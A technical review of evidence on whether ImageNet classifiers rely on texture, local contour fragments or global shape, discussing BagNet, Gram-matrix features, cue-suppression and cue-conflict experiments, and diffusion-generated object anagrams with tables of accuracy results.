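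The few remaining 3×3 convolutions determine the receptive field. Each one widens it by twice the distance, in pixels, between neighbouring units in its input. In BagNet-33 there are five of them, with distances of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels, so the width is

1 + 2 × (1 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 33 pixels.

Without the last 3×3 convolution, the patch is 17 pixels wide, and without the last two it is 9. Brendel notes in *bag of local features models*, the code published with the paper, that users run the network on the whole image, but that this is equivalent to splitting the image into patches.

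The network represents each patch i as a list of 2,048 numbers, zᵢ. It then averages these lists over all n patches and applies a linear readout, as ResNet-50 does. The score for class c is

score(c) = w(c) · (z₁ + … + zₙ)/n + b(c)

= [(w(c) · z₁ + b(c)) + … + (w(c) · zₙ + b(c))] / n.

Each term in the second line is the score one patch would get by itself. The image's score is therefore the average of its patches' scores and does not depend on their order.

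Suppose an image has three patches, and the network represents each one with two numbers. The readout weights are (2, −1) for "cat" and (−1, 1) for "elephant", and both constants are zero.

| Patch | Representation | Cat score | Elephant score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip of an ear | (3, 0) | 6 | −3 |
| Fur | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Grey wall | (0, 2) | −2 | 2 |
| Average | (1.33, 1) | 1.67 | −0.33 |

Applying the readout to the average representation gives 2 × 1.33 − 1 = 1.67 for "cat" and −1.33 + 1 = −0.33 for "elephant", the same as averaging the patch scores. The network classifies the picture as "cat" wherever the ear is, even below the fur.

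ResNet-50 satisfies the same equation because it also averages over positions before a linear readout. But its representation at one position can depend on most of the image, so it could encode that an ear is above an eye. BagNet-33's representation at one position depends only on a patch covering 2.2% of a 224 × 224 image.

BagNet can still use how edges fit together within a patch, and a 33-pixel patch can contain an eye or a beak. Shuffling the tiles of a photograph can change BagNet's answer slightly, because some patches cross the cuts. But for a given set of patches, their arrangement has no effect. Brendel and Bethge point out that five separate wheels would give such a model more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of an actual bicycle would.

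### Accuracy at 9, 17 and 33 pixels

With 17-pixel patches, BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. Top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first choice, is lower. The table compares Doshi and colleagues' 2025 measurements of the original networks with results for a retrained version.

| Patch width | Share of the image | Top-1, original networks | Top-1, retrained | Top-5, retrained |
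|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 0.2% | 41.4% | 46.1% | 70.4% |
| 17 pixels | 0.6% | 55.1% | 58.3% | 80.8% |
| 33 pixels | 2.2% | 61.3% | 65.5% | 86.3% |

The retrained results come from berenslab's *BagNets v2*, a code repository that also reports a fault in the original networks. Some of their layers have weights close to zero and contribute almost nothing to the output, but they add noise in less precise arithmetic. The original BagNet-33 had a top-1 accuracy of 66.7% in full 32-bit arithmetic, 64.2% in a faster format that recent software uses by default on newer graphics cards, and 58.0% in mixed 16-bit arithmetic. The 61.3% in the table is within that range, so lower precision may partly explain it. The retrained network scored 65.5% in all three formats, so it is the better guide to how accurate a classifier can be with 33-pixel patches.

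### What the accuracy shows about ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues report that an ordinary ResNet-50 has a top-1 accuracy of 76.1% and a top-5 accuracy of 92.9%. BagNet-33 comes within about 11 points of it on top-1 and 7 on top-5, so most of the task doesn't require global shape. One successful patch classifier is enough to show that the information is in the patches, regardless of how other networks work.

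Brendel and Bethge collected the patches that gave BagNets the most evidence for various classes. BagNets recognized flamingos by their beaks, grooms by the place where the suit meets the neck, and book jackets by the text on the cover. For the tench, a large fish, the evidence was often fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the camera. BagNets also made errors this way, such as labeling a picture of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because the cut edges of a cucumber looked like a green apple.

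BagNet shows that global shape is largely unnecessary for ImageNet, but it is weak evidence about whether texture matters more than local contour fragments. A beak or an eye within a small patch is a piece of shape by most definitions, and Brendel and Bethge found that most of the evidence BagNet used lay around the shapes of objects or on distinctive details. BagNet therefore only partly supports the claim for which Geirhos and colleagues cited it, that recognizing textures could be enough for ImageNet.

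The remaining gap to ResNet-50 can't all be attributed to global shape either, because a ResNet-50 can also recognize parts wider than 33 pixels and respond to combinations of features that an average of separate scores cannot capture. Brendel and Bethge suggest using BagNets to measure how much of any new task can be solved from patches of a given size, as a lower bound on performance.

Geirhos and colleagues did this for Stylized-ImageNet, training the networks on either ImageNet or Stylized-ImageNet and testing them on both. The table shows top-5 accuracy, where random guessing would score 0.5%.

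| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% | 16.4% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 48.9% | 4.2% |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 29.3% | 2.5% |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 10.0% | 1.4% |

Shrinking the patches reduces accuracy much more on stylized images than on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that Stylized-ImageNet removes local texture cues and forces a network to combine information over long distances. But BagNet-33's top five predictions still included the correct class for almost half of the stylized images, so some local cues survive, probably contour fragments. ResNet-50's 30-point advantage over BagNet-33 could also come from medium-sized parts of an object rather than its whole shape.

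### Texture features that suffice for classification

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, had already found that a classifier can work without the positions of a network's features. They represented a texture by the Gram matrices of several layers of VGG-19, which style transfer also uses to represent style. If one channel responds with 1, 0 and 2 at three positions and another with 0, 1 and 1, the matrix entry for the pair is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 2. Rearranging the positions in the same way for both channels does not change the sum.

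For each layer of VGG-19, Gatys and colleagues computed the Gram matrices of the ImageNet training images and trained a linear classifier to identify objects from them. Accuracy rose from layer to layer, and top-5 accuracy reached 87.7% at the last pooling layer, compared with 88.6% for the complete network. They argued that a classifier can identify an object without using the positions of its features because a convolutional filter responds to a feature wherever it appears and the task doesn't require locating the object.

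Geirhos and colleagues cite this result alongside BagNet as a sign that local information may be sufficient. It is weaker evidence than BagNet because its features aren't local. A unit in VGG-19's last pooling layer has a receptive field 268 pixels wide, which is wider than the 224-pixel image. Such a unit could in principle respond to a whole cat, and the Gram matrix would retain that response without its location.

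The Gram matrix is also a detailed summary. With 512 channels it has 131,328 distinct entries, while the layer it summarizes has only 25,088 activations. It may discard little besides position, so a linear classifier's success is less surprising than the word "texture" suggests.

*Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) describes the Gram matrix as a statistical summary that discards spatial information. Gatys and colleagues found a small exception, in which a yellow box near the lower left corner of a source image reappeared towards the same corner of the generated textures. Some of VGG-19's channels respond only along the image borders, perhaps because the network pads its input with zeros, so those channels carry information about position into the Gram matrix.

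### Texturised photographs

Gatys and colleagues also used the Gram matrices to generate images. They adjusted the pixels of random noise by gradient descent until its Gram matrices matched those of a source image. When the source was a photograph of a scene or object, the result kept local structure but lost the overall arrangement. Matching more layers preserved larger regions. The method failed when they used a VGG network with random weights, so it depends on trained features.

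Brendel and Bethge used such texturised photographs to test whether VGG-16 ignores the arrangement of parts, as a BagNet does. Its accuracy fell from 90.1% on the original images to 79.4% on the texturised ones (evidently top-5 accuracy, as VGG-16's top-1 accuracy is much lower). In the examples they show, the object is very hard for a person to recognize. They conclude that VGG-16 relies on the statistics of local features rather than global shape.

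This test favours VGG-16, because the procedure chooses pixels to reproduce the feature statistics of a VGG network. An image that looks scrambled to people may have VGG-16 features much closer to the original's. Still, the Gram matrices don't specify where each feature should appear, and VGG-16's fully connected layers could have used position. A network whose decisions depended heavily on layout should have lost more than 11 points. The result also agrees with Baker and colleagues' test, in which VGG-19 classified silhouettes correctly after their parts had been rearranged by hand.

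The same test can't be run on ResNets and DenseNets (a family in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones) because the synthesis method doesn't work with them. Brendel and Bethge say the reasons are not fully understood, but suggest that these networks may combine distant parts of an image in more complex ways.

### Masked regions

In a BagNet, the effect of one region on a class score doesn't depend on other regions that are far enough away. If someone hides two distant patches, the score falls by the sum of the amounts it would fall if they hid each patch alone. For an image x, the prediction is

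score(x) − score(x with all patches hidden) = sum over i of [score(x) − score(x with patch i hidden)].

A network that combines parts can violate this equation. Suppose it adds 6 points to its "cat" score if at least one ear is visible. Hiding either ear alone doesn't change the score, so the right side is 0, but hiding both ears lowers the score by 6 points.

Brendel and Bethge divided images into square patches and replaced every second patch in every second row with its average colour, which hid about a quarter of the image. They measured how much the score changed when they hid all these patches together, and correlated this with the sum of the changes when they hid each patch alone. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart. Interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks.

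The correlation is a looser test than the equation, because it would still be perfect if hiding all the patches always did three times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. The VGG-16 result therefore shows that the two quantities rise and fall together, but not that the network simply adds up evidence. The stronger interactions in deeper networks are harder to dismiss, since those networks depart from the equation even on this looser test.

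### Shared errors and shared locations

The scores of BagNets and VGG-16 were also correlated, at 0.70 for BagNet-9, 0.79 for BagNet-17 and 0.88 for BagNet-33. Brendel and Bethge treat this as only a first hint, because it does not show how the networks reached their decisions. They also found that BagNet-33 and ordinary networks tended to be accurate on the same classes. This is weak evidence too, because some classes are harder than others whatever strategy a classifier uses.

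In their last test, Brendel and Bethge checked whether ordinary networks depend on the same places in an image as BagNets. A BagNet scores each patch separately, so plotting the scores gives a heatmap of the evidence for a class. They hid the 100 squares of 8 × 8 pixels with the highest heatmap scores, about 13% of the image, and recorded how much probability an ordinary network still gave to its leading class. A lower probability means that the heatmap found places that mattered more to the network. For comparison, they used four standard methods that compute a heatmap from the tested network itself, of which DeepLIFT did best.

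| Network tested | DeepLIFT on the same network | Heatmap from BagNet-17 | Heatmap from BagNet-33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 16.2% | 15.1% | 19.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 37.9% | 26.3% | 29.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| DenseNet-169 | 42.3% | 32.6% | 35.9% |

BagNet-17's heatmaps beat DeepLIFT on all four networks, even though they came from a different network that sees much smaller parts of an image. BagNet-33's heatmaps beat it on all but VGG-16. The parts of an image that matter to a BagNet therefore also matter to ordinary networks.

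However, networks can depend on the same place for different reasons. An animal's face provides good local fragments, but it is also where the arrangement of eyes, ears and nose is most informative, so hiding it would harm a network that relies on either. In the same test, the deeper networks kept much more of their confidence than VGG-16 did, which Brendel and Bethge take as a sign that deeper networks use larger spatial relationships.

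According to the paper's abstract, deep networks have improved on earlier bag-of-features classifiers mostly through "better fine-tuning rather than by qualitatively different decision strategies". The discussion makes the weaker claim that many networks follow a similar strategy "at least in part", and the results support this version. VGG-16 resembles a BagNet in several tests, but the deeper networks differ from it in the masking tests, and the texturised images provide no evidence about them.

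### Why equal accuracy does not show equal strategy

BagNet's accuracy alone is no evidence of how AlexNet or ResNet-50 classifies images. The cues in a photograph usually indicate the same class, so classifiers that use different cues will mostly give the same answer.

Two classifiers can also succeed on the same images simply because both are accurate. If VGG-16 is right on 90.1% of images and BagNet-33 on 87.6%, and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 78.9% of images and both are wrong on 1.2%. They would agree about 80% of the time even if they used different strategies. Some images are hard for any classifier, which would raise the figure. Agreement is evidence of a shared strategy only to the extent that it exceeds this baseline.

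Networks with similar accuracy can behave differently when shape and texture conflict. AlexNet and BagNet-17 are about equally accurate on ImageNet, but only AlexNet learned shape as easily as texture from Hermann and colleagues' cue-conflict images. This comparison shows what the networks can learn, not necessarily what they use to classify photographs.

Video BagNet (TU Delft, 2024) makes a similar comparison for video, using versions of a ResNet-50-based network that can relate frames only within a window of 1, 9, 17 or 33 frames. Versions with short windows were robust to changes in the order of the smaller actions that make up an activity, while versions with long windows were sensitive to it. Here a wider view did lead the networks to depend on arrangement, although arrangement in time may be more useful for recognizing actions than arrangement in space is for naming objects in ImageNet.

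### Patch-only models since BagNet

Later models that see only small patches have also classified images fairly accurately, though less accurately than ordinary networks. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods* (2021) returned to something like the visual vocabulary, but built it from only 2,048 patches picked at random from the billions in ImageNet.

*Bag of Image Patch Embedding Behind the Success of Self-Supervised Learning* (Chen, Bardes and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to networks that learn without labels. Methods such as SimCLR usually train on pairs of crops that vary widely in size, but Chen and colleagues used patches of a fixed size. They averaged the representations of many patches and trained a linear readout on the result, so the positions of the patches could not affect the classification.

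With 32-pixel patches, top-1 accuracy on ImageNet was 62%, close to BagNet-33's, even though the network had learned its features without labels. The researchers' best patch-based result on ImageNet, from averaging 16 patches, was 67.9%, against 73.2% for the standard version of the same method, VICReg. They suggest the gap may be due to training settings that they did not tune for patches.

On smaller datasets, the patch versions nearly matched the standard ones. With SimCLR on ImageNet-100, which has 100 of the ImageNet classes, averaging 48 patches gave 76.2% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for a standard network that saw the central part of the image. Each patch was 100 pixels wide and covered about a fifth of the image, so it could contain an animal's whole head. The result therefore supports the claim that a classifier can ignore how large parts fit together, which is weaker than BagNet's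 claim.

Chen and colleagues also compared patches with whole images in a VICReg network they trained in the standard way. As they averaged the representations of more random 100-pixel patches, the average came closer to the network's representation of the whole image. This suggests that the whole-image representation is roughly the average of its parts, much as in a BagNet. But it could still contain information about how the parts are arranged, since a linear probe can recover a cue that has little effect on distances, as it did with shape in AlexNet.

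Small receptive fields can also help defend against adversarial patches, which are printed or digital stickers that make a network give the wrong answer. If each feature depends on only a small window, a sticker can corrupt only the features whose windows touch it. *PatchCURE* (2023) builds defences this way, using BagNets with receptive fields of 17, 33 and 45 pixels and a vision transformer with a small receptive field. An ordinary vision transformer is not a patch-only model, because attention connects its patches.

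Patch-only networks can be very accurate when the evidence is local. In *This actually looks like that* (2024), a BagNet classified retinal images with 99.0% accuracy, and a version that explains its decisions by comparing patches with learned examples reached 97.8%. Signs of disease can be small spots, so this success does not extend to objects that people recognize by their overall shape.

On ImageNet, ordinary networks have improved much more than BagNets since 2019. Doshi and colleagues report a top-1 accuracy of 84.1% for a DINOv2 vision transformer, nearly 19 points above the retrained BagNet-33. Some of that difference may come from using larger parts or global shape, but DINOv2 also differs in architecture and training. The retrained BagNets had only 90 epochs of conventional training on ImageNet, so we can't tell from their accuracy how well a patch-only network could do with modern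 methods and more data.

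## Removing shape, texture or colour from images

BagNet shows how much a classifier can achieve without the arrangement of an object's parts, but not how much an ordinary network depends on that arrangement. Burgert and colleagues measured dependence by weakening one cue in a photograph and checking how much accuracy remained. A cue-conflict test records which of two opposing cues wins. In a suppressed image, all the remaining cues still indicate the right class, but there are fewer of them. The measure is

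retained accuracy = accuracy on the altered images / accuracy on the originals.

If removing a cue lowers a network's accuracy from 95% to 76%, the network has kept 80% of its original accuracy. Burgert and colleagues interpret a large loss as reliance on the removed cue.

### How the transformations work

Burgert and colleagues disrupt shape by cutting the image into a grid of tiles and shuffling the tiles. They call this suppression of global shape when the grid is 3 × 3 and suppression of local shape when it is 6 × 6. In a 224-pixel image, the tiles are about 75 pixels wide in the 3 × 3 grid and about 37 in the 6 × 6 grid. Greyscale conversion removes colour.

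For texture they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. A neighbour at distance d, with a colour difference of Δ, gets the weight

exp(−d² / 2σ_s²) × exp(−Δ² / 2σ_c²).

Burgert and colleagues set σ_c to 170. A colour difference of 50 gives a second factor of 0.96, so faint variations in fur average out. A difference of 400, close to that between black and white, gives a factor of 0.06, so the borders of a zebra's stripes largely survive.

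They checked the transformations on 800 ImageNet photographs. They used two measures of fine detail as proxies for texture, and two measures of how closely a transformed image's edges matched the original's as proxies for shape.

| Transformation | Texture score (original = 100) | Shape score (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 52 | 80 |
| Gaussian blur | 35 | 66 |
| Shuffled tiles, 6 × 6 | 100 | 18 |
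| Rotated tiles, 6 × 6 | 100 | 29 |

Each transformation mainly affects its intended cue, but not to the same degree. The filter leaves about half of the texture score, while shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the shape score. A network may therefore lose less accuracy from the filter because the filter removes less of the cue it targets.

The scores can also be misleading. The shape measures compare edges position by position, so they fall whenever something moves. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), shifting a photograph sideways by five pixels substantially lowered its shape score, although the object was the same. Shuffling tiles preserves every contour fragment inside each tile, but the score counts those fragments as lost. The texture measures are capped at 100, so they can't reflect the false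 edges that shuffling creates where unrelated tiles meet.

### What people and networks lose

Burgert and colleagues tested 20 people and a range of networks on 16 everyday categories with 50 photographs each. Each person saw only one version of any photograph, for a fifth of a second, and then chose a written category name or "not clear". The table shows retained accuracy.

| | No global shape (3 × 3) | No local shape (6 × 6) | Less texture | No colour |
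|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (2023, convolutional) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet (2019, convolutional) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT (2020, transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| DeiT (2021, transformer) | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP (2021, transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

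The standard ResNet-50 lost far more from the 6 × 6 shuffle than from the texture filter, and so did people. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. CLIP came closest to people in every column except colour, where EfficientNet was closer. Burgert and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training on captions makes it more like people.

Compared with people, though, the standard ResNet-50 was especially sensitive to texture. With the filter, it lost 20.5% of its accuracy and people lost 2.1%, a tenfold difference. With the 6 × 6 shuffle, it lost about three times as much as people did. Ratios between small losses are unstable, and the gap in percentage points is largest for local shape, but the result fits the older claim that these networks depend on texture more than people do.

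The 3 × 3 test gives little information about global shape. People kept 97% of their accuracy on it, even though they are sensitive to the arrangement of parts, as the experiments with scrambled silhouettes showed. A 75-pixel tile of a photograph can contain a whole head or wheel, which is often enough to name the object.

The 6 × 6 result isn't evidence that networks rely on anything larger than small patches. With tiles 37 pixels wide, roughly 98% of the 33-pixel windows in an image cross a cut, as do about two thirds of the 17-pixel windows. A network that only added up evidence from 33-pixel patches, as BagNet-33 does, would therefore also do badly on the shuffled images. "Local shape" in this experiment means whatever a network extracts from unbroken regions a few dozen pixels wide.

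### False edges and modern training

Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the two-pixel-wide tile borders from a shuffled image onto the intact original, which added the grid lines without moving any tiles.

| Network | Grid | Lines only | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 4 × 4 | 81% | 55% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 8 × 8 | 54% | 7% |
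| ResNet-50, modern | 8 × 8 | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 8 × 8 | 91% | 35% |

They correctly conclude that the lines alone do not explain the whole effect of shuffling, but on the 8 × 8 grid the lines account for about half of the standard ResNet-50's loss and two thirds of the modern one's. Some of that loss may come from the lines interrupting real contours, since they also cross the object.

The apparent benefit of modern training has a similar problem. Many recent networks train with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training photograph into another. In Burgert and colleagues' list of training settings, the eight networks trained with CutMix kept 44% to 76% of their accuracy on the 6 × 6 shuffle, and the four trained without it kept 22% to 42%. The list draws on scattered documentation, so individual entries may be wrong, and the two groups differ in other ways. Still, training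 with CutMix may make a network more accurate on shuffled tiles without changing how it uses shape. Burgert and colleagues mention this kind of overlap between training and test among their limitations. The grid-line test is some evidence against this explanation, because the modern ResNet-50 was no more tolerant of an 8 × 8 grid of lines than the standard one.

### Photographs that ResNet-50 already recognized

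For each category, Burgert and colleagues chose 50 photographs, mostly those that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence. They balanced the photographs across subclasses and added some by hand for airplanes, knives and ovens.

This choice probably makes the networks look less dependent on any single cue. In a photograph that ResNet-50 classifies easily, several cues may each be enough for the right answer, so removing one has little effect. The selection also favours the standard ResNet-50, which classified 95.4% of the original photographs correctly. The modern version classified 93.1% correctly, even though it is about six points more accurate on ImageNet overall.

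A further analysis used all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Averaged over classes, ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy after the texture filter and 24% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. The loss from the filter nearly doubled, from 20% in the earlier analysis to 38%, while the loss from shuffling barely changed. Part of the increase must come from the harder task, since telling apart breeds of dog requires finer detail than telling a dog from a boat. Shuffling still reduced accuracy more than the filter did, both on average and in 88% of the classes. It had unusually little effect on classes such as corn, zebra, stone wall and guacamole, as one would expect if it leaves repeating patterns largely intact.

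The scoring rule made less difference. Burgert and colleagues counted a network's answer as correct only if the network gave it more than half of the total probability. When they accepted the most probable category instead, the standard ResNet-50 kept 36% without local shape and 84% after the texture filter.

### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five medical and five remote-sensing datasets. The medical networks generally depended most on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have no colour. The texture filter reduced the performance of the remote-sensing networks much more than that of networks for everyday photographs, probably because classes such as farmland and residential area are patterns with no characteristic outline.

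Starting from ImageNet weights made the remote-sensing networks up to 20% less sensitive to the loss of texture and colour, and slightly more sensitive to the loss of shape. All the networks had the same architecture, so the differences come from the images and the training.

### Are these networks "not biased towards texture"?

The paper's abstract claims that convolutional networks are "not inherently texture-biased", which is narrower than the title's claim that there is no texture bias. The differences between training methods and domains support the narrower claim well.

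The title of Burgert and colleagues' paper is harder to defend, because texture bias usually means a preference for texture in conflict tests, and they did not run one. They object to the cue-conflict images, partly because texture covers the background. Doshi and colleagues got higher scores by masking the background texture, but this does not show that the preference disappears.

The claim also depends on how one separates local shape from texture. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns, high-frequency variation and fine surface detail, and they count the contours of an object's parts as shape, so an eye or a beak is shape. Fish scales are harder to classify, because each scale has a contour and the array of scales is a texture. If the scales have strong outlines, the bilateral filter keeps much of the pattern. Shuffling interrupts any pattern that extends across a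 cut, so it can weaken a network's response to texture even though the pixel measures show no loss.

Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the features are interdependent and that suppression only reduces them. They also suppressed two cues at once in ImageNet and four smaller photograph collections. Accuracy was highest with shape alone, lower with texture alone and close to zero with colour alone. This strengthens the case for shape, but the "shape alone" images were filtered greyscale images that kept some of their texture.

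Their results do contradict a strong form of the texture hypothesis, in which networks rely almost entirely on fine surface detail. A ResNet-50 that relied only on such detail should have lost more than a fifth of its accuracy when the filter removed half of that detail.

### Matching the damage

Jiang and colleagues tried to correct for the unequal strength of the transformations. They described each image by the strength of its detail at several scales in 21 regions, and projected these numbers onto the directions that best separate the 16 categories in unaltered photographs. If J is the scatter between category averages divided by the scatter within categories, their index of damage is

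SDI = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images).

If J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, SDI is 0.25. They removed texture by blurring images and disrupted shape with grid distortion, which warps the picture smoothly and so doesn't create false edges. They then compared accuracy at equal SDI.

At equal SDI, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of Burgert and colleagues' ranking.

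Changing the transformations was enough to change the ranking for most of the networks, so the matching may not be what reversed it. At one representative setting of each transformation, without any matching, four of the five networks already lost more from blur than from distortion. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% under blur and 72% under distortion. Blur also removes small parts and weakens contours, so a loss from blur is not purely a loss of texture. A warped image keeps most of its local pieces in roughly the same arrangement.

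The projection used to compute the index J has up to 512 dimensions but is fitted to only 800 photographs, so it can separate those photographs better than it would separate new ones. Almost any alteration would then lower J, including some that leave the category just as recognizable. Three other measures of separation gave broadly similar trends.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the networks' features. They fitted linear models that predict people's brain responses to photographs from a network's features, then gave the networks blurred or distorted versions of the photographs. The predictions worsened less for the five transformers than for the convolutional networks. The transformers also generally kept more classification accuracy, so in these models the greater robustness is present in the features as well as the decisions.

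### Both tests on the same networks

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) trained small networks from scratch on tiny images of striped squares and dotted circles. Either shape or texture alone was enough to classify these images. Kayyam then ran a conflict test on the same networks, with the shape-texture pairing reversed, and suppression tests, with texture alone and with shape alone.

Networks that had been nearly perfect when the cues matched followed texture when the cues conflicted. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Kayyam concludes that a network can be sensitive to shape and still follow texture when the two conflict. According to the abstract of the published paper, *Position*, evidence for shape bias usually reflects reliance on local fragments.

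Texture covered the whole of each texture-only image so that no outline was visible. This gave the network more texture than it saw in training, which may have inflated the texture scores. The images are also much simpler than photographs, although Kayyam repeated the test with textured handwritten digits and clothing.

Kayyam makes the broader claim that convolutional architecture causes texture bias and that more data will not remove it. His comparison supports this only weakly, because a fully connected network, which has no convolutions, and a small vision transformer also favoured texture. Hermann and colleagues found that architecture had only small effects on texture bias, and that convolutional networks learn shape at least as easily as texture when trained on images whose shape and texture conflict.

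### High shape bias without greater sensitivity to shuffling

Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, ran both tests on several versions of ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They were mainly interested in event cameras, which record changes in brightness and so capture moving edges more reliably than surfaces. They trained a network on ImageNet labels and the predictions of a second network, which had learned from event-camera recordings of the same photographs.

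| ResNet-34 training | Shape bias | Accuracy on edge drawings | Loss from shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 21.2% | 10.8% | Reference |
| ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | 42.8% | 25.8% | About the same |
| ImageNet with event-camera predictions | 37.5% | 13.3% | Larger |

Adding Stylized-ImageNet to the training data doubled the network's shape bias, though it stayed below 50%, and more than doubled its accuracy on edge drawings. But its accuracy fell with finer grids in much the same way as the ordinary network's, so the added training did not make it depend more on how the tiles fit together. The simplest explanation is that it became better at using local contours, which survive inside the tiles.

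The event-trained network had a slightly lower shape bias than the ordinary network but was more sensitive to shuffling. When Kihara and colleagues retrained both with a stronger recipe, the event-trained network kept 53% of its accuracy on a 4 × 4 shuffle, against 71% for the ordinary one. They take this as evidence that the event-trained network depends on large-scale shape. The larger drop could also come from the false edges that shuffling adds, which should do the most harm to a network that relies on edges. The event-trained network also did worse than the ordinary one under heavy pixelation, which breaks real contours and adds block edges.

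### Which claims contradict each other

The main measurements are compatible, because ResNet-50 can follow texture in most cue-conflict images and still lose more accuracy from a 6 × 6 shuffle than from a texture filter. The two-feature network from the beginning of this report can show how. Its readout adds a shape feature s, which is ±1, and a texture feature t, which is ±3. Suppose the sum also has random noise with a standard deviation of 2. The filter halves t. Shuffling also halves t, because the cuts interrupt patterns, and it removes s.

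| Image | Shape + texture | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intact cat | 1 + 3 = 4 | 98% correct |
| Filtered cat | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 89% correct |
| Shuffled cat | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 | 77% correct |
| Cat shape, elephant texture | 1 − 3 = −2 | 84% "elephant" |

In the suppression test, this network would appear to rely more on shape, although it gives texture three times the weight. If each transformation had removed one cue completely and left the other alone, the network would have been right 93% of the time without shape and 69% without texture, and texture would have ranked first in both tests. Unequal interventions alone can therefore produce opposite rankings, but the example does not show that this happened with ResNet-50.

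Geirhos and colleagues describe ImageNet-trained networks as biased towards recognizing textures rather than shapes, while Burgert and colleagues describe them as relying mostly on local shape. These general descriptions contradict each other, at least in wording. Much of the disagreement would disappear if both groups used the same word for a patch of eye or fur, since they agree that pieces of the image matter a great deal.

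Jiang and colleagues' ranking of shape and texture contradicts Burgert and colleagues'. Neither ranking is secure, because the result changes with the transformation used and there is no agreed way to remove equal amounts of shape and texture.

The claims about architecture also contradict each other, and here the evidence is more one-sided. When local shape was removed, ResNet-50 kept 28% or 62% of its accuracy depending on how it was trained, and training on Stylized-ImageNet made the same architecture shape-biased. An architecture may make some cues easier to learn, but changes this large are hard to reconcile with a fixed texture bias in convolutional networks.

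## Images built from the same pieces in different arrangements

Shuffling the tiles of a photograph destroys the object's layout, but it also adds false edges and leaves nothing recognizable. Doshi and colleagues avoided part of this problem with image pairs they call object anagrams. The two images in a pair contain the same 16 square pieces, arranged to show different animals, such as a wolf and an elephant. A classifier that only added up evidence from the separate pieces would give both images the same answer, so it would get at least one wrong.

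### How a diffusion model makes an anagram

A diffusion model generates a picture from random noise. At each of many steps it predicts, guided by a text prompt, which part of the current image is noise, and a program then removes some of that noise. Doshi and colleagues adapted a method that Geng, Park and Owens published in 2024, which makes a single image fit two prompts. For a wolf and an elephant, each step works like this:

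1. The model predicts the noise in the current image, given the wolf prompt.
2. The program moves the 16 tiles into the second arrangement, and the model predicts the noise again, given the elephant prompt.
3. The program moves the tiles of the second prediction back to their first positions, combines the two predictions and removes that noise.

The finished image shows a wolf, and the same pieces in the second arrangement show an elephant. All the prompts ask for a painting "with simple black paint texture on a grey background", so surface texture reveals little about which animal is shown. The images are 256 pixels wide and the pieces are 64. Because the model is guided to produce a coherent animal in both arrangements, contours tend to continue across the joints in each, unlike in a shuffled photograph.

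### A score that requires both answers

The configural shape score is the share of pairs for which a network classifies both animals correctly. There are nine labels (bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf), so random guessing scores 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2%. A network that assigned the same label to both images of every pair would score 0%.

The score is much stricter than ordinary accuracy. If a network names a proportion a of the single images correctly, its score can range from 2a − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) to a. ResNet-50, which scored 16.7%, could therefore have named up to 58% of the images correctly. Doshi and colleagues report that even low-scoring networks can classify single anagram images, and take this as a sign that the black paint is not the main obstacle.

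The main set contains 72 pairs, or 144 images. Nine animals form 72 ordered pairs, so each probably has one anagram. Every score Doshi and colleagues report is a multiple of 1/72, apart from rounding, so each pair accounts for 1.4 percentage points. For a network that scores around 60%, the standard error is about 6 points.

They later made a set of 1,440 pairs, which reduces the standard error to about 1.3 points, and tested all the networks again. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.99, so the ranking doesn't depend on the particular 72 pairs, although any fault in how the images were made would affect both sets.

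### Scores of 86 networks

| Network | Pairs correct, of 72 | Score | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | 1 | 1.4% | 55.1% |
| BagNet-9 | 2 | 2.8% | 41.4% |
| BagNet-33 | 4 | 5.6% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 12 | 16.7% | 76.1% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | 17 | 23.6% | 76.4% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 44 | 61.1% | 84.1% |
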